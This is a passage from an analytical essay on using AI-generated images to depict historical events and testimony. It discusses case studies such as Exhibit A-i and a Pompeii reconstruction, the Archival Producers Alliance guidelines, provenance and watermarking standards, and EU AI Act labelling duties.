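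Zhang does not claim that the result shows what the building really looked like, and warns that a draft can anchor people, pulling their judgement towards whatever they saw first. The false-memory experiments give good reason to worry about this, especially since Zhang's narrators would be recalling things from decades ago rather than minutes ago. The elders describe the building before they see any picture of it, which offers some protection. For a historian, the recording of that first conversation is much better evidence than any agreement the elders reach after looking at each other's drafts.

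Keeping every version does not fully solve the problem, because narrators correct only what they remember. If neither elder ever noticed the roof, the generator's roof tiles will stay through every round and look as definite in the last version as the door the elders argued about. The interviewer could ask about each visible thing and note what nobody remembers, which would make the archive far more useful but the interview much longer. Zhang leaves evaluating the procedure with participants to future work.

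### What a daughter expected to see

Something close to steps two and three has happened in one family. The artist Sara Oscar lectures at the University of Technology Sydney. Her mother migrated from Thailand to Australia in 1974, while pregnant with her, and the family has no photographs of the journey. For her project *Counterfactual Departures*, Oscar wrote prompts for the image generator Midjourney, using her mother's age, clothing and stage of pregnancy, and her own idea of how a woman travelling alone to white Australia must have felt.

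One of the first pictures shows her mother in an oversized grey suit, among suitcases and scattered plastic bags in a car park that looks like Los Angeles. The picture is a stereotype of a poor-looking Asian woman with luggage, which Oscar explains with a phrase from the artist Hito Steyerl. Steyerl calls generated pictures "mean images" because they show what is statistically typical and because the result can be unkind.

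Some of this came from Oscar's own prompts. The prompt she published with one of these pictures specifies a suit, bags and an airport car park in Bangkok. Another, for a different picture, calls for a "theatrical gesture" in the style of Jean-Martin Charcot, the nineteenth-century French neurologist known for photographs of women diagnosed with hysteria. Oscar admits to an "over-emphasis on how the past should have looked". She already had her own idea of a frightened migrant, and a generator that fills gaps with typical details was unlikely to produce an image that challenged it.

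Oscar's mother contradicted her, saying "no, it wasn't like that, I came to Australia with dignity". After that, Oscar cared less about getting the picture right and used the images to start conversations. She calls this memory-work, a term for processing the past by talking about photographs and other objects. The wrong picture was useful to the family because it prompted her mother's correction, which she might never have made otherwise. The correction is more informative about the journey than the later image of a woman in a green and white dress carrying papaya.

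Other projects have let witnesses choose a picture but given them less say in it. For an Israeli exhibition in 2023, an operator typed Holocaust survivors' accounts into Midjourney as they spoke. Euronews (2023) describes Raissa Gurewitsch, born in Belarus in 1941, holding the bloodstained pink coat that she said her murdered brother had worn. The program made four pictures of a small child in a pink coat, and she chose the closest likeness. She was at most four when the war in Europe ended, so she can have had little memory of his face to compare them with. Ynetnews reports that another survivor recognised her mother in a picture made from a description. Recognising her may have meant a great deal to the survivor, but a stranger cannot learn from the picture what her mother looked like. The generated face may also gradually replace the remembered one.

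### Exhibit A-i

The largest attempt to illustrate testimony in this way concerns the camps on Nauru and Manus. The Australian law firm Maurice Blackburn spent more than 300 hours taking accounts from people who had been detained there and filed 59 witness statements for a class action against the government. In 2021 Australia's High Court ruled in another case that indefinite immigration detention was lawful, and the class action collapsed. The firm would normally have discarded the files after seven years, but almost all the witnesses urged it to find another way for people to hear their accounts.

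In 2023 the firm published 32 of the statements as a book and website called *Exhibit A-i*, with pictures made in Midjourney. ABA Journal's *Generative AI creates fake images that bring to life real stories* reports 134 pictures. A designer from the advertising agency Howatson+Company worked with each refugee for up to a week, adjusting the pictures to match what the person remembered. Jennifer Kanis, the lawyer in charge, told CNN that the firm had used AI instead of commissioning artists so that the refugees would have more control.

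One survivor, who goes by the name Arina, told ABA Journal that she had trouble sleeping and sometimes could not breathe properly during the consultations. She cried for two hours over the first rough pictures and concluded that they had to accompany her story. Saman, an Iranian who spent nine months on Manus, had described patching holes in his mosquito net at night. He told CNN that the pictures came "very, very, very close to reality".

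That is a stronger endorsement than any other generated scene in this field has received, because it comes from someone who was there. But it covers only what Saman could judge. The picture depends on his word, so it gives a reader who doubts him no more reason to believe him. Kim Wade, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, told CNN that realistic pictures still make a claim feel more believable, and that warnings do not remove the effect. The effect would be just as strong for a false claim. ABA Journal raises the question of what would happen if officials generated a gentler version of the camps. Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting faked images at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that the same technology can also be used to spread lies. The officials' pictures would differ from the refugees' only in the testimony behind them.

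The agency also blurred the distinction between generated images and photographic evidence. In an award entry on the advertising site Love the Work, it stated that there was no visual evidence from the camps and that survivors had generated the first. In fact, the Iranian refugee Behrouz Boochani had secretly shot a film on Manus with a mobile phone, *Chauka, Please Tell Us the Time* (2017). The agency also told the trade site LBB that it had consulted photojournalists so that the images would have the composition and quality of real photography. Its creative director, Gavin Chimes, had been thinking of the man in front of the tanks in Beijing and the girl burned by napalm in Vietnam. Much of the force of those photographs comes from the man and the girl having been in front of a camera, which the agency could not imitate.

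The confusion that the village filmmaker fears followed almost at once. The *Guardian* identified the pictures as AI-generated but called them "photographs" in captions and put camera icons under them. Farid pointed out that the images themselves carried no label. Havlin (2023), in *How AI raises new as well as age-old questions about 'documentary' photography*, reports a plan to place the pictures in stock libraries beside real photojournalism, where a picture editor could find them without the statements. I think even a supporter of the project could not defend that plan, because the pictures are honest only with the statements attached.

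Havlin also reports that the agency entered *Exhibit A-i* for a design award as documentary photography. The judges refused to consider it as such, moved it to conceptual photography and shortlisted it there. Jess Crombie, who teaches ethics and communications at the London College of Communication, thought the process of making the pictures mattered more than the pictures themselves. She argued that because people who had lived through detention were making the editorial decisions, the result could be more authentic than the work of an outsider who takes pictures for a couple of days. She was using "authentic" in heritage scholars' broader sense, which concerns whose account it is. In the archival sense, the pictures are authentic only while the book's explanation stays with them.

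### What six photographers saw

Martinez and colleagues used *Exhibit A-i* to start the discussion in their interviews. One photographer liked the idea of giving AI tools to people who need to make their own statement. Another saw a way to tell a child's story without linking the child's face to it for life.

Their reactions to the actual pictures were much harsher. One statement describes waiting all day at a police station to report a beating, until the officer said his shift was about to end. Its picture shows a policeman and another person. A photographer with nearly 50 years' experience as an editor called it purely literal because it conveyed nothing of the waiting. Another wanted to believe the text, but the image made his brain go "liar, liar" and led him to question the stories themselves. A third said that if the photographs are fake, readers will dismiss the interviews, nobody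 will look at the island, and the refugees will have suffered for nothing.

The reactions of six people can't be generalized to the public. All six work in the United States, none had used the tools, and all have a professional interest in photographs made with cameras. Some of what put them off, such as odd body proportions, was a flaw in the generators of 2023. But the reader in the British newsletter experiment made the same inference from picture to text when they assumed that the whole article was generated.

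In the interviews, the photographers approved of communities controlling the tool, yet they still saw clichés even though the refugees had largely controlled it. A finished picture doesn't show who corrected it. Viewers can learn that only from the accompanying text or from earlier versions, which is a good argument for Zhang's archive.

Photographers can also share control with their subjects without using an image generator. Adam Ferguson set up the frame and exposure for portraits of migrants and let the sitters decide when to take the picture. Charlotte Schmitz photographed women and gave them the pictures to decorate with their own nail polish. These methods still produce a camera's record of the person, but they only work with people who are alive and willing to take part. They can't show what happened in a camp that has since closed or a village that has burned.

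### The Revolution in eight-second shots

At the end of January 2026, *Time* magazine's studio and Primordial Soup, an AI company founded by the film director Darren Aronofsky, released the first episodes of *On This Day… 1776*. Each short film dramatises an event of the American Revolution for its 250th anniversary. The first shows George Washington raising a flag over Prospect Hill, and the second shows Thomas Paine writing the pamphlet *Common Sense*.

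People did more of the work on the docudrama than some critics assumed. Orland (2026) reports in *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* that human writers wrote the scripts and union actors recorded the voices. Artists drew storyboards and gathered visual references for the characters and places. They fed these and the script to a video generator, which made one shot at a time, and editors joined and cleaned up the results. An anonymous production member told Orland that a usable shot might come on "the first take or the 12th take or the 40th take", and that each few-minute film took weeks. Orland writes that Google DeepMind was not involved, but heise online's *AI Slop* lists its tools among those used.

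The same person explained why the shots are so short. Something is much more likely to go wrong in 20 seconds than in eight, and then the team has to start again. If the chance of a visible fault were 5% in each second, independently, the chances of a clean shot would be

$$0.95^{8} \approx 0.66 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

so the longer shot would need nearly twice as many attempts, each of them two and a half times as long. The 5% is invented, but any constant rate gives the same kind of penalty.

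The New Republic's *The Revolutionary Crappiness of Darren Aronofsky's On This Day … 1776* objects to the frantic cutting and the lack of shots showing where anyone is, which is one of the main complaints about the series. The reviewer suspects that the filmmakers felt no duty to build a physical world because nothing on screen was real. The cost of long shots is a simpler explanation and probably the right one, though the effect on viewers is the same.

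The review also says that the actors' voices do not match their mouths, and that King George III has no pores and a forehead covered in fine lines, like the etching on banknote portraits. The generator may have learned eighteenth-century skin partly from engravings, which would fit the HistVis finding that models associate a period with the medium used to depict it. PetaPixel's *Darren Aronofsky Debuts AI-Generated Series on the American Revolution* reports that some of the text on Paine's pamphlet is illegible. That is a worse mistake than the king's skin, because copies of the pamphlet survive and anyone can read them.

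In the producers' defence, Orland's source said they could never have filmed the Revolution on location with their budget. Ben Bitonti, the president of Time Studios, said that AI was "allowing storytellers to go places they simply couldn't before". Ubirata Online's *Benjamin Franklin and The Battle of Brooklyn — in AI?* also quotes the companies' historical aim of presenting the Revolution as "a fragile experiment shaped by those who fought for it".

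That aim would have suited the argument about gaps well. Most of those who fought were farmers, labourers and enslaved or free Black men, and few of them left a portrait. But the first episodes centre on Washington, Franklin, Paine and the king, whom painters portrayed from life and actors have played many times. No camera recorded these men, but the series mainly lacked a budget rather than a record of their faces. Saving money is a legitimate reason to use a tool, but Li and Lu found that audiences were least willing to accept it.

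Viewers left many hostile comments on the first films, and YouTube marked them as "altered or synthetic content", a label that does not show which lines or rooms have a source. Orland's source promised that the episodes would improve as the team learned. In July, Pearl (2026) was still unpersuaded, especially by the scenes with Franklin, but reported in *Darren Aronofsky's Company That Makes Very Bad AI Movies* that the company had just raised a large sum from investors. The bad reviews had evidently not deterred investors or other filmmakers. In October, the director Ava DuVernay said that AI in her documentary *14th* had brought people "closer to that time in history", according to The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI* (2026).

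### The man with the mortar

In April 2026 the Archaeological Park of Pompeii published its first AI reconstruction of a victim of the eruption of 79 CE. Archaeologists had found the remains of two men near a cemetery outside the Porta Stabia, a southern gate of the city. One had a terracotta mortar, a heavy bowl for grinding food. ABC News' *Archaeologists at Pompeii use artificial intelligence to reveal face of one victim* reports that the archaeologists think he held it over his head to protect himself from falling volcanic stones. The park worked with a laboratory at the University of Padua, which combined algorithms and photo retouching with data from the dig, according to Euronews (2026).

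The picture shows a man running through a street full of debris with the mortar above his head and Vesuvius erupting behind him. The sources support some of these details much better than others. The mortar and the place where he died are known from excavation. That he used the mortar as a helmet is a good inference, because Pliny the Younger wrote that people tied pillows over their heads, though he was describing a party at Stabiae, a few kilometres away, and had the story from others. Whether this man ran, which street he took and how he looked at that moment are guesses. Measuring the bones can narrow down the shape of a face, but not its expression.

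Gabriel Zuchtriegel, the park's director, made a modest claim for the method. He said that AI, "if used well", could help renew classical studies by "illustrating the classical world in a more immersive way" (quoted in Smithsonian magazine). The running figure is an illustration, but ABC announced in its headline that AI had revealed the victim's face. The park had experts, a real skeleton and a published excavation, and the press still presented a guess as a discovery. A second version of the picture, with only the man's position and the mortar drawn in full and the rest in outline, would have made that mistake less likely.

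### Survivors as children

Museums and memorial groups sometimes have a living witness whom young people ignore. Liberation75, a Canadian organisation for Holocaust education, ran a campaign in 2024 to persuade education ministers to make the subject compulsory in Grade 6, when pupils are about 11. LBB's *Young Again Never Again* (2024) explains that the campaign showed five survivors as young again because children tend to ignore old people and listen to other children.

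Each survivor agreed to take part and needed a childhood photograph, which few survivors have. The team filmed them telling their stories, restored the photographs and used AI to place the young faces over those of body doubles. Dykowsky adds in *Best Use of AI* that young performers from Eastern Europe helped to drive clones of the survivors' voices, so that the accents matched the survivors' home regions. The survivors saw the films before the launch and, by LBB's account, found them enormously moving.

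The speakers clearly consented to being recreated, whereas viewers of the Antarctic film objected to reviving a dead man who could not agree. The faces are also based on traces, but the films invent the occasion, since no child of ten sat before a camera and told this story. The person telling it has had a lifetime to understand and partly forget what happened, and historians consider that distance when they use testimony. The woman who dictated her memories of the village fire was about 48. If the filmmaker showed her speaking as a girl of eight, viewers might mistake a memory for a report from the week of the fire.

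Liberation75's survey had found that one in three North American students thought the Holocaust was exaggerated or invented, or were not sure that it happened. Showing synthetic footage to an audience that already has doubts is risky because it gives deniers something fake to point at, although the recordings of the real survivors can be used to answer them. Showing one class the elderly speaker and another the child would be an easy way to test whether the gain is worth the risk. LBB lists no such comparison among its results, which include the survivors' reactions and a new requirement in Manitoba that coincided with the launch.

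### Who decides, who agrees and who can tell

| Case | Who controls the details | Consent of the people shown | Can viewers tell what is attested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's procedure (proposed) | Narrators, by repeated correction | Narrators take part; others they remember may not | Largely, from the saved versions and notes |
| *Counterfactual Departures* | Oscar, then her mother's objections | Her mother took part | Partly, from prompts and Oscar's essay |
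| *Exhibit A-i* | Refugees with a designer | Witnesses agreed; others in the scenes did not | Only with the statement alongside |
| *On This Day… 1776* | Writers, artists and editors | Impossible | No |
| Pompeii victim | Archaeologists and a laboratory | Impossible | Only by reading about the dig |
| *Young Again Never Again* | Campaign team, using survivors' stories and photographs | All five agreed | Partly; the join between photograph and double is invisible |

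Testimony projects have the consent of their witnesses, but not necessarily of the people those witnesses describe. One witness in *Exhibit A-i* described a man who burned himself to death, and the book contains a picture of a body in flames. Witnesses must be free to tell such stories, but the dead man did not choose to appear in this one, and his family might recognise the event even if they don't recognise the figure.

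The witnesses were best placed to control the details, and only they could say that a picture was wrong about something no document records, as Oscar's mother did. This limits the argument for using generated images to fill gaps in the photographic record more than its supporters admit. The argument covers everyone cameras missed, including people who lived before photography, but witnesses can correct pictures only of events within living memory. For older events, the makers have to rely on experts, who can rule out a wrong bowl or a misprinted pamphlet but can't judge from memory whether a face is right.

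In the 1940s, an interviewer could have asked the woman who saw the fire where the neighbours stood and whether the riders wore uniforms, and she might have known. The filmmaker can generate as many drafts of the scene as the budget allows, but no witness is left to correct them.

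## Which rules keep a generated image from passing as evidence?

No witness is left to correct the village film, so viewers depend on its makers to tell them which pictures are records. In the spring of 2023, Rachel Antell learned that some filmmakers had no plan to do that. Antell is an archival producer, someone who finds, checks and licenses old photographs and footage for documentaries. She and her colleague Jennifer Petrucelli were working on a film that covered several centuries, and the directors had asked for photographs of a woman from the early 1900s. After a long search, the two were confident that none existed, but then they saw one in a cut of the film.

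In the Society of American Archivists' *Archives in Context* (2026), Antell recalls that filmmakers said of one picture, "Oh, we didn't find it. We created it." She adds that she and Petrucelli could not tell it was fake, even up close. In Nieman Lab's earlier *Documentary filmmakers publish new AI ethics guidelines. Are news broadcasters next?* (2024), the directors brought her the generated pictures themselves. In both accounts, she asked how they would tell the audience that the images were generated, and they had no answer.

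Antell, Petrucelli and Stephanie Jenkins, who makes historical documentaries with Ken Burns, founded the Archival Producers Alliance that year. More than 100 people signed its open letter, which alleged that productions had pressed archival producers to use generated newspaper clippings and fake "historical" images to save time and money.

### Jennifer Pan's hands

The Alliance presented a draft of its guidelines at a documentary conference in April 2024. That same week, according to 404 Media's *Netflix Doc ‘What Jennifer Did’ Uses AI Images*, viewers were accusing the Netflix documentary *What Jennifer Did* of doing what the draft warned against. The film is about Jennifer Pan, a Canadian woman whom police accused of arranging the attack that killed her mother in 2010. Her case was still before the courts when the film came out.

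The suspicious pictures show a cheerful young Pan in a red dress. PetaPixel's *Netflix Accused of Using AI Photos in True Crime Documentary* (2024) notes two fingers on her left hand, a misshapen ear and an overlong front tooth. According to NPR (2024), the pictures accompany an interviewee's description of Pan as bubbly, happy and confident. They therefore serve as evidence for that description, so changing her face is more serious than changing a decorative background.

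Netflix would not comment to NPR. Jeremy Grimaldi, the film's executive producer, told the *Toronto Star* that the photographs were real. He said "the foreground is exactly her" and that the filmmakers had altered the background to protect their source. NPR reported that he denied using AI. The Mary Sue objected that he had only mentioned "different tools", such as Photoshop, and had not ruled AI out.

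His reply does not explain the faults people had noticed, because Pan's hands, tooth and ear are all in the foreground. Somebody may have sharpened a small, blurred snapshot with an AI enhancement program, without meaning to deceive anyone. The magazine Documentary warns that such programs, which used to restore what was in a picture, now generate what could plausibly be there. Anyone with the original snapshots could check by comparing the two versions, as readers did with the coloured portraits from Tuol Sleng.

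### What the Alliance asks of filmmakers

The Archival Producers Alliance published the final version of its *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries* in September 2024. The guidelines begin with the value of primary sources, the records that people made at the time of an event. An archive may be biased, but historians can find out who made a photograph and why, and argue about it. According to the guidelines, generated material has "perceived authority, yet no accountability of authorship."

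The Alliance does not forbid generated scenes, but places them on a continuum with re-enactment and asks for the same care over accuracy. It also asks filmmakers to consider whether an image may later circulate as a real historical record, and how the generator's bias, or a company's attempt to correct it, may have shaped the image. Most film and photograph archives remain undigitised, so generators have been trained on an incomplete record.

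Antell worries mainly about how little generated pictures cost. She told Nieman Lab that they are "free and fast", whereas people who spend thousands on actors and a camera crew will research a scene properly. But money makes a film more careful only if someone spends it on research, and her argument fits the directors who surprised her better than it fits the makers of *On This Day… 1776*, who spent weeks on each short film and still put illegible text on Thomas Paine's pamphlet.

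The Alliance also sees good uses for AI. *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) used it to replace the faces of gay and transgender people in danger, and *Another Body* (2023) did the same for victims of fake pornography. Petrucelli told Cole, in *The Dilemma of Documentary Proof*, that some groups' histories are missing from the archives, which is another reason to use AI. *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance* (Squire, 2026) describes a third case, the documentary *On Top*. The director wanted her subject, Jaime, to read old diary entries aloud, but Jaime had since transitioned and hormones had changed their voice. A voice generator recreated the earlier voice from old recordings and followed the inflections of Jaime's new reading. Jaime took part throughout and could object to anything that sounded wrong.

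Before simulating a real person's face or voice, filmmakers should look for genuine material showing that person at the time and place depicted, seek the person's consent, and take extra care when the person cannot consent. The village filmmaker could therefore generate anonymous neighbours fairly freely, but would have to look for a photograph of the schoolteacher, and probably for her relatives, before generating her face.

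Under the guidelines, the production team should put a temporary watermark on every generated picture so that an editor does not mistake it for archive material. The team should also keep a cue sheet, a log like the one productions already keep for music, listing the prompt, the software version, the date, any reference picture and its copyright status, and where the generated material appears in the film.

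For the audience, the suggested methods include:

- a caption or small symbol on the picture itself
- a distinctive frame, picture shape or colour for all generated material
- a narrator or character who says that AI made it
- notices at the start and end, credits for the tools and the people who used them, and a mention in trailers

The Alliance advises against relying on opening and closing notices alone, because some viewers tune in late or see only an excerpt. It asks for the most care when filmmakers make a real person appear to do or say something, alter or create footage of a real event or place, or generate a realistic historical scene that never occurred. The burning village is created footage of a real event, so a title card at the start would not be enough.

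The rule for archive material is to keep its original form or tell the audience that it has been altered. Animating a photograph, as in the Iwo Jima clip, suggests that a film camera was there, so a filmmaker who animated a 1902 photograph of the main street would have to say so. Extending a picture beyond its edges may add people or buildings, and even adding empty space can change its meaning.

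But the guidelines exempt minor retouching, restoration and increases in resolution unless these change a picture's meaning in a way that could mislead, and leave filmmakers to judge when that happens. This is a large gap, because if somebody did sharpen Pan's snapshots with AI, they could have sincerely believed that the guidelines did not apply. A simple test would be to compare the enhanced picture with the original and check whether it adds anything a viewer might take as a fact about the person.

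A later tool kit provides documents for following the guidelines. The Archival Producers Alliance's *APA GenAI Tracker / Cue Sheet* is a template for the log, and Squire reports that the kit also covers credits and the information insurers need. Jenkins advises marking generated images in pitch reels as unusable in the finished film, which would have caught the problem Antell ran into.

Archives are also developing safeguards, because a fake can enter a film through their collections. When Antell and her colleagues asked about sixty people at an archivists' meeting whether generative AI worried them, everyone raised a hand, but only about three had a plan. The Trust in Archives Initiative responded with *New Tools to Support Archives in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), which gives archives questions to ask about a record before accepting it, shared terms for describing generated and altered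 material, and licence templates governing how film and publishing projects may use archival material.

Some broadcasters have stricter rules. In 2024, CBS News told Nieman Lab that it did not allow AI to recreate historical events or replace archive footage. A ban is easier to apply than any label, but it would rule out the village film's generated fire scene, and the filmmaker would have to use actors, drawings or footage of the river instead.

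Under the Alliance's rules, viewers learn that the fire is generated but not which parts of it come from the letter. The cue sheet would show that the prompt mentioned thatch but not coats, but it goes to lawyers, insurers and distributors, not to viewers.

### Showing the guesses

Specialists in ancient buildings faced this problem long before image generators, because a computer model of a ruined temple needs a roof even if none survives. Their best-known standard is the London Charter for the Computer-Based Visualisation of Cultural Heritage, which grew out of a 2006 meeting and whose current version dates from 2009. Under the charter, makers should use computer visualisation only where it is the most suitable method, and should identify and evaluate their sources systematically.

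The London Charter says that users should be able to tell whether an image shows a site's existing state, a restoration based on evidence or a hypothetical reconstruction, and how uncertain it is. It also says that makers should publish their paradata, including the decisions that led from the sources to the image. A 2008 charter from ICOMOS, an international body of conservation specialists, also calls for alternative versions where the same evidence supports more than one.

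For one frame of the village film, the paradata might look like this:

| In the picture | Source | What the makers would state |
|---|---|---|
| Thatch burning after dark | Teacher's letter, written that week | Attested |
| Men on horseback | Teacher's letter | Attested; their number is a guess |
| Neighbours carrying bedding to the river | Memory dictated forty years later | Attested by one person who was eight |
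| Riders' coats | None | Unknown; one version with uniforms, one with farm coats |
| Harness, faces, chimneys | None | The generator's choice |

Paradata of this kind handle the uncertainty about the coats better than any label, because they record that nobody knows what the riders wore. Alternative versions are also much cheaper to make with a generator than with a painter. The film could show the riders in uniform and then, a few seconds later, in farm coats, while the narrator explains that either is possible. Even then, viewers may remember only the version they found more vivid, or conclude that there were just two possibilities, when some riders may have worn uniforms and others farm coats.

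One problem with applying the Charter to generators is that it assumes a person chose the shape of each roof and can explain why. Someone using a diffusion model can list the prompts but can't say why a horse is wearing a particular strap, so somebody has to check whether a source supports each visible thing in the finished frame. That is slow work for a film with hundreds of shots. The table also doesn't help someone who sees only an eight-second clip.

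### Records attached to the file

Engineers have tried to make information about a picture travel with it. The most widely adopted system is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It works as follows:

1. The software that makes or edits a picture writes a short record, which can include the tool, the date, the edits and any earlier picture it started from.
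2. It computes a hash of the file, a short code that comes out differently if anything in the file changes.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can use a matching public certificate to check who signed them and whether the file has changed since.

If the filmmaker generated the fire from the 1902 street photograph, the credentials could list that photograph as an ingredient. But the signature verifies who signed the record, not whether the image is historically accurate. If an archive signed its scan of the 1902 print, the signature would show that the scan came from the archive and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the print was genuine or that the archivist had dated it correctly.

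The record is also easy to lose. Many websites rebuild a picture when someone uploads it and discard the attached information, and a screenshot is a new file without it. A forger can also delete the record. The signature exposes tampering with the record, but most files have no record, so a missing one doesn't reveal that someone deleted it.

Invisible watermarks are harder to lose than attached records because they are part of the picture. The generator slightly changes the brightness or colour of many pixels, making an invisible pattern that a matching detector can recognise. Google's SynthID is a well-known example. The pattern often survives compression, cropping and screenshots, which destroy attached records. Newer versions of Content Credentials can use a watermark to recover a lost record from an online database.

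Determined people can still remove a watermark. In a 2023 paper, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues added random noise to watermarked pictures, then used a generative model to remove the noise. The results looked nearly the same, but the detector missed the watermark in more than 90% of the pictures that used one supposedly resilient scheme. People who run an open model on their own computer can usually turn the watermark off instead.

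The hardest thing to interpret is a picture with no mark at all. Suppose that marks survive on a share $s$ of the generated pictures in circulation, and that genuine photographs never carry one. When a check finds nothing, the odds that the picture is generated fall only by a factor of $1-s$:

$$\frac{P(\text{generated}\mid\text{no mark})}{P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{no mark})} = (1-s)\,\frac{P(\text{generated})}{P(\text{genuine})}$$

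A schoolbook editor might think a picture of the 1905 raid is equally likely to be generated or genuine. If half of the marks on generated images survive and the editor finds no mark on this one, the chance that it is generated is still one in three. Finding a mark is much stronger evidence, since false alarms are rare in a well-made system.

### What European law now requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Organisations and professionals who use a generator must tell people when a picture, sound or video is a deep fake. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains that a hidden mark does not meet this second duty, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools.

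Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a film company with a turnover of €400,000 would risk at most €12,000.

The Act's definition of a deep fake is broader than the everyday one, which is usually a false video of a real person. It covers AI-made or AI-altered material that resembles existing people, places, objects or events and that somebody would wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful," whether or not anyone intended to deceive. The Commission's explanation of those two terms matches the distinction between authenticity and accuracy.

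The word "existing" matters most for history. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets it to include things that exist, could plausibly exist or "could have plausibly existed", and mentions scenes evoking historical events. That would cover images of the invented Cascadia earthquake as well as those of the village, if someone made the earthquake images professionally and viewers might take them for real. This broad interpretation can be defended because an invented event can deceive people as thoroughly as an altered one, but the Act's wording counts against it. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could take a narrower view. The question matters less for the filmmaker, because the village existed and the fire happened.

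The Commission says untrue or inauthentic scenes in documentaries are likely to mislead an audience. But it does not count an AI cartoon based on a picture of a historical event as a deep fake, or a film in which real actors perform in front of generated ancient buildings. The filmmaker could therefore avoid the duty by drawing the riders in silhouette.

Makers of "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works have a lighter duty: they must still disclose a deep fake, but in a way that does not spoil the work. A work that is both creative and informative counts as informative. A feature film about the fire could therefore acknowledge its generated scenes discreetly, while a documentary using the same eight seconds would normally need a clear label. The Commission says realistic generated Holocaust scenes on public social media do not qualify for the lighter duty. This supports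 the memorials' demand for labels but not for removal.

An AI-written article on a matter of public interest needs no label if a competent person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Pictures have no such exemption, so a filmmaker would still have to label an AI-generated scene even if a historian had checked it for accuracy.

Article 50 places no duty on several people who matter to the village film. A hobbyist who generates a scene for private, non-professional purposes is exempt, as are platforms and others who only pass on what someone else generated. However, the Digital Services Act lists prominent labelling among the steps the largest platforms may take to reduce risks. The filmmaker must consider the foreseeable audience, including children, older people and those who start watching halfway through, but need not anticipate what strangers do with the scene. Someone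 who crops out the label and posts the clip as "village raid, 1905" may therefore not breach Article 50.

The guidelines also exempt deep fakes generated before 2 August 2026 from labelling. AI-written text on public matters does need a label if it was still unpublished on that date, but the guidelines do not extend this rule to pictures. A scene generated in July 2026 and broadcast the following spring would apparently need no label.

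In principle, the Act applies to content farms outside Europe, because posting a deep fake on the open internet counts as aiming it at European audiences. But a national regulator may not pursue a page in Pakistan that earns 67 cents a post.

### A genre of its own

Photorealistic generated scenes still lack a convention that viewers recognise. Bötel-Azzinnaro, the filmmaker who compared two versions of her Antarctic documentary, proposes to create one under the name "inference journalism". The term would mean openly using AI to recreate scenes or people from real-world "anchors", such as a photograph or a sound recording. Viewers who saw the name would expect a reconstruction, much as viewers of a docudrama expect actors.

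The name is better than "AI-generated" because it describes what the picture is for as well as how it was made. It also excludes pictures made from a prompt alone. Most of the generated shots in her own film would qualify, but the cartoonish penguin would not, because it is the one clip made that way.

How the proposal applies to the village depends on what counts as an anchor. A scene that starts from a 1902 photograph of the main street clearly has one. A letter is testimony, not a trace, so it may not count. If letters count, many generated scenes qualify, including some that take only a few words from their source. If they don't, the proposal excludes many events from before photography and some of the people who most need pictures of their past.

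The word "inference" may also mislead viewers. A historian infers by reasoning from evidence about the case, as the Pompeii team did when it concluded that the man had used his mortar as a helmet. In machine learning, inference means running a trained model. The riders' generated clothing is an inference only in this second sense, but viewers could easily assume that someone reasoned it out from evidence. A filmmaker could avoid this confusion by using "inference" only for details that somebody reasoned out from the anchors, and saying that the model filled in the rest.

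Bötel-Azzinnaro's definition of the genre includes people, although fewer than half of each audience in her study would accept AI recreations of the dead. Her experiment could not test the genre because neither film was labelled with its new name.

### Evidence that any of this works

The guidelines have spread widely for a voluntary code. Dozens of organisations and more than 50 filmmakers, including Ken Burns and Michael Moore, endorsed them at the launch. Jenkins and Antell say that universities teach them, and that a common application form for documentary funding now has a section on AI and points applicants to them. But the Alliance cannot enforce them, and Eugen Bräunig, one of its members, told Keogan, in *Work in Progress*, that on some productions it is unclear who is responsible for tracking generated material. The endorsements show that filmmakers want guidance, but nobody seems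 to have measured whether fewer viewers now mistake generated scenes for records.

In the label experiments, nearly half of the British readers who saw a notice under a generated picture still answered that AI had not made it, which supports the advice to use several kinds of disclosure at once. The experiments did not test a distinctive frame or a narrator's explanation, which look like the most promising methods for a documentary. A frame is harder to miss than a line of small text and stays with the picture if someone reposts the whole image, though anyone can crop it out.

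Watermarks have had at least one clear success with a historical image, when OpenAI's checking tool found the hidden mark in the fake photograph of 1903. Content Credentials have done worse. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a generated video with credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that it was artificial, in a notice in the video's description. Most of the platforms either removed the credentials or didn't show them. The test came before the European deadlines, which may have improved the marking, but Article 50 does not require platforms to display the information in the marks.

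It is too early to judge the law. Possin collected concentration-camp posts in the summer of 2026, around the time the duty began, and found that 44% carried a label, which gives a rough baseline. If the same search a year later finds a similar share, Article 50 will have done little to increase the labelling of such images.

We lack evidence on how audiences use paradata. Historians and archaeologists can use a table of sources to criticise a reconstruction, but probably few viewers would open one after a television programme. A fair test would show the village film to three groups, one with only a label in the corner, one with a framed picture and a narrator, and one with the sources and both versions of the riders on screen. Some weeks later, the researchers would ask everyone whether a camera had recorded the fire, whether the fire really happened, and what the riders wore. Labels can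 help viewers answer the first question but might make their answers to the second worse. The right answer to the third is that nobody knows, and only the group that saw both versions would have had much chance to learn that.
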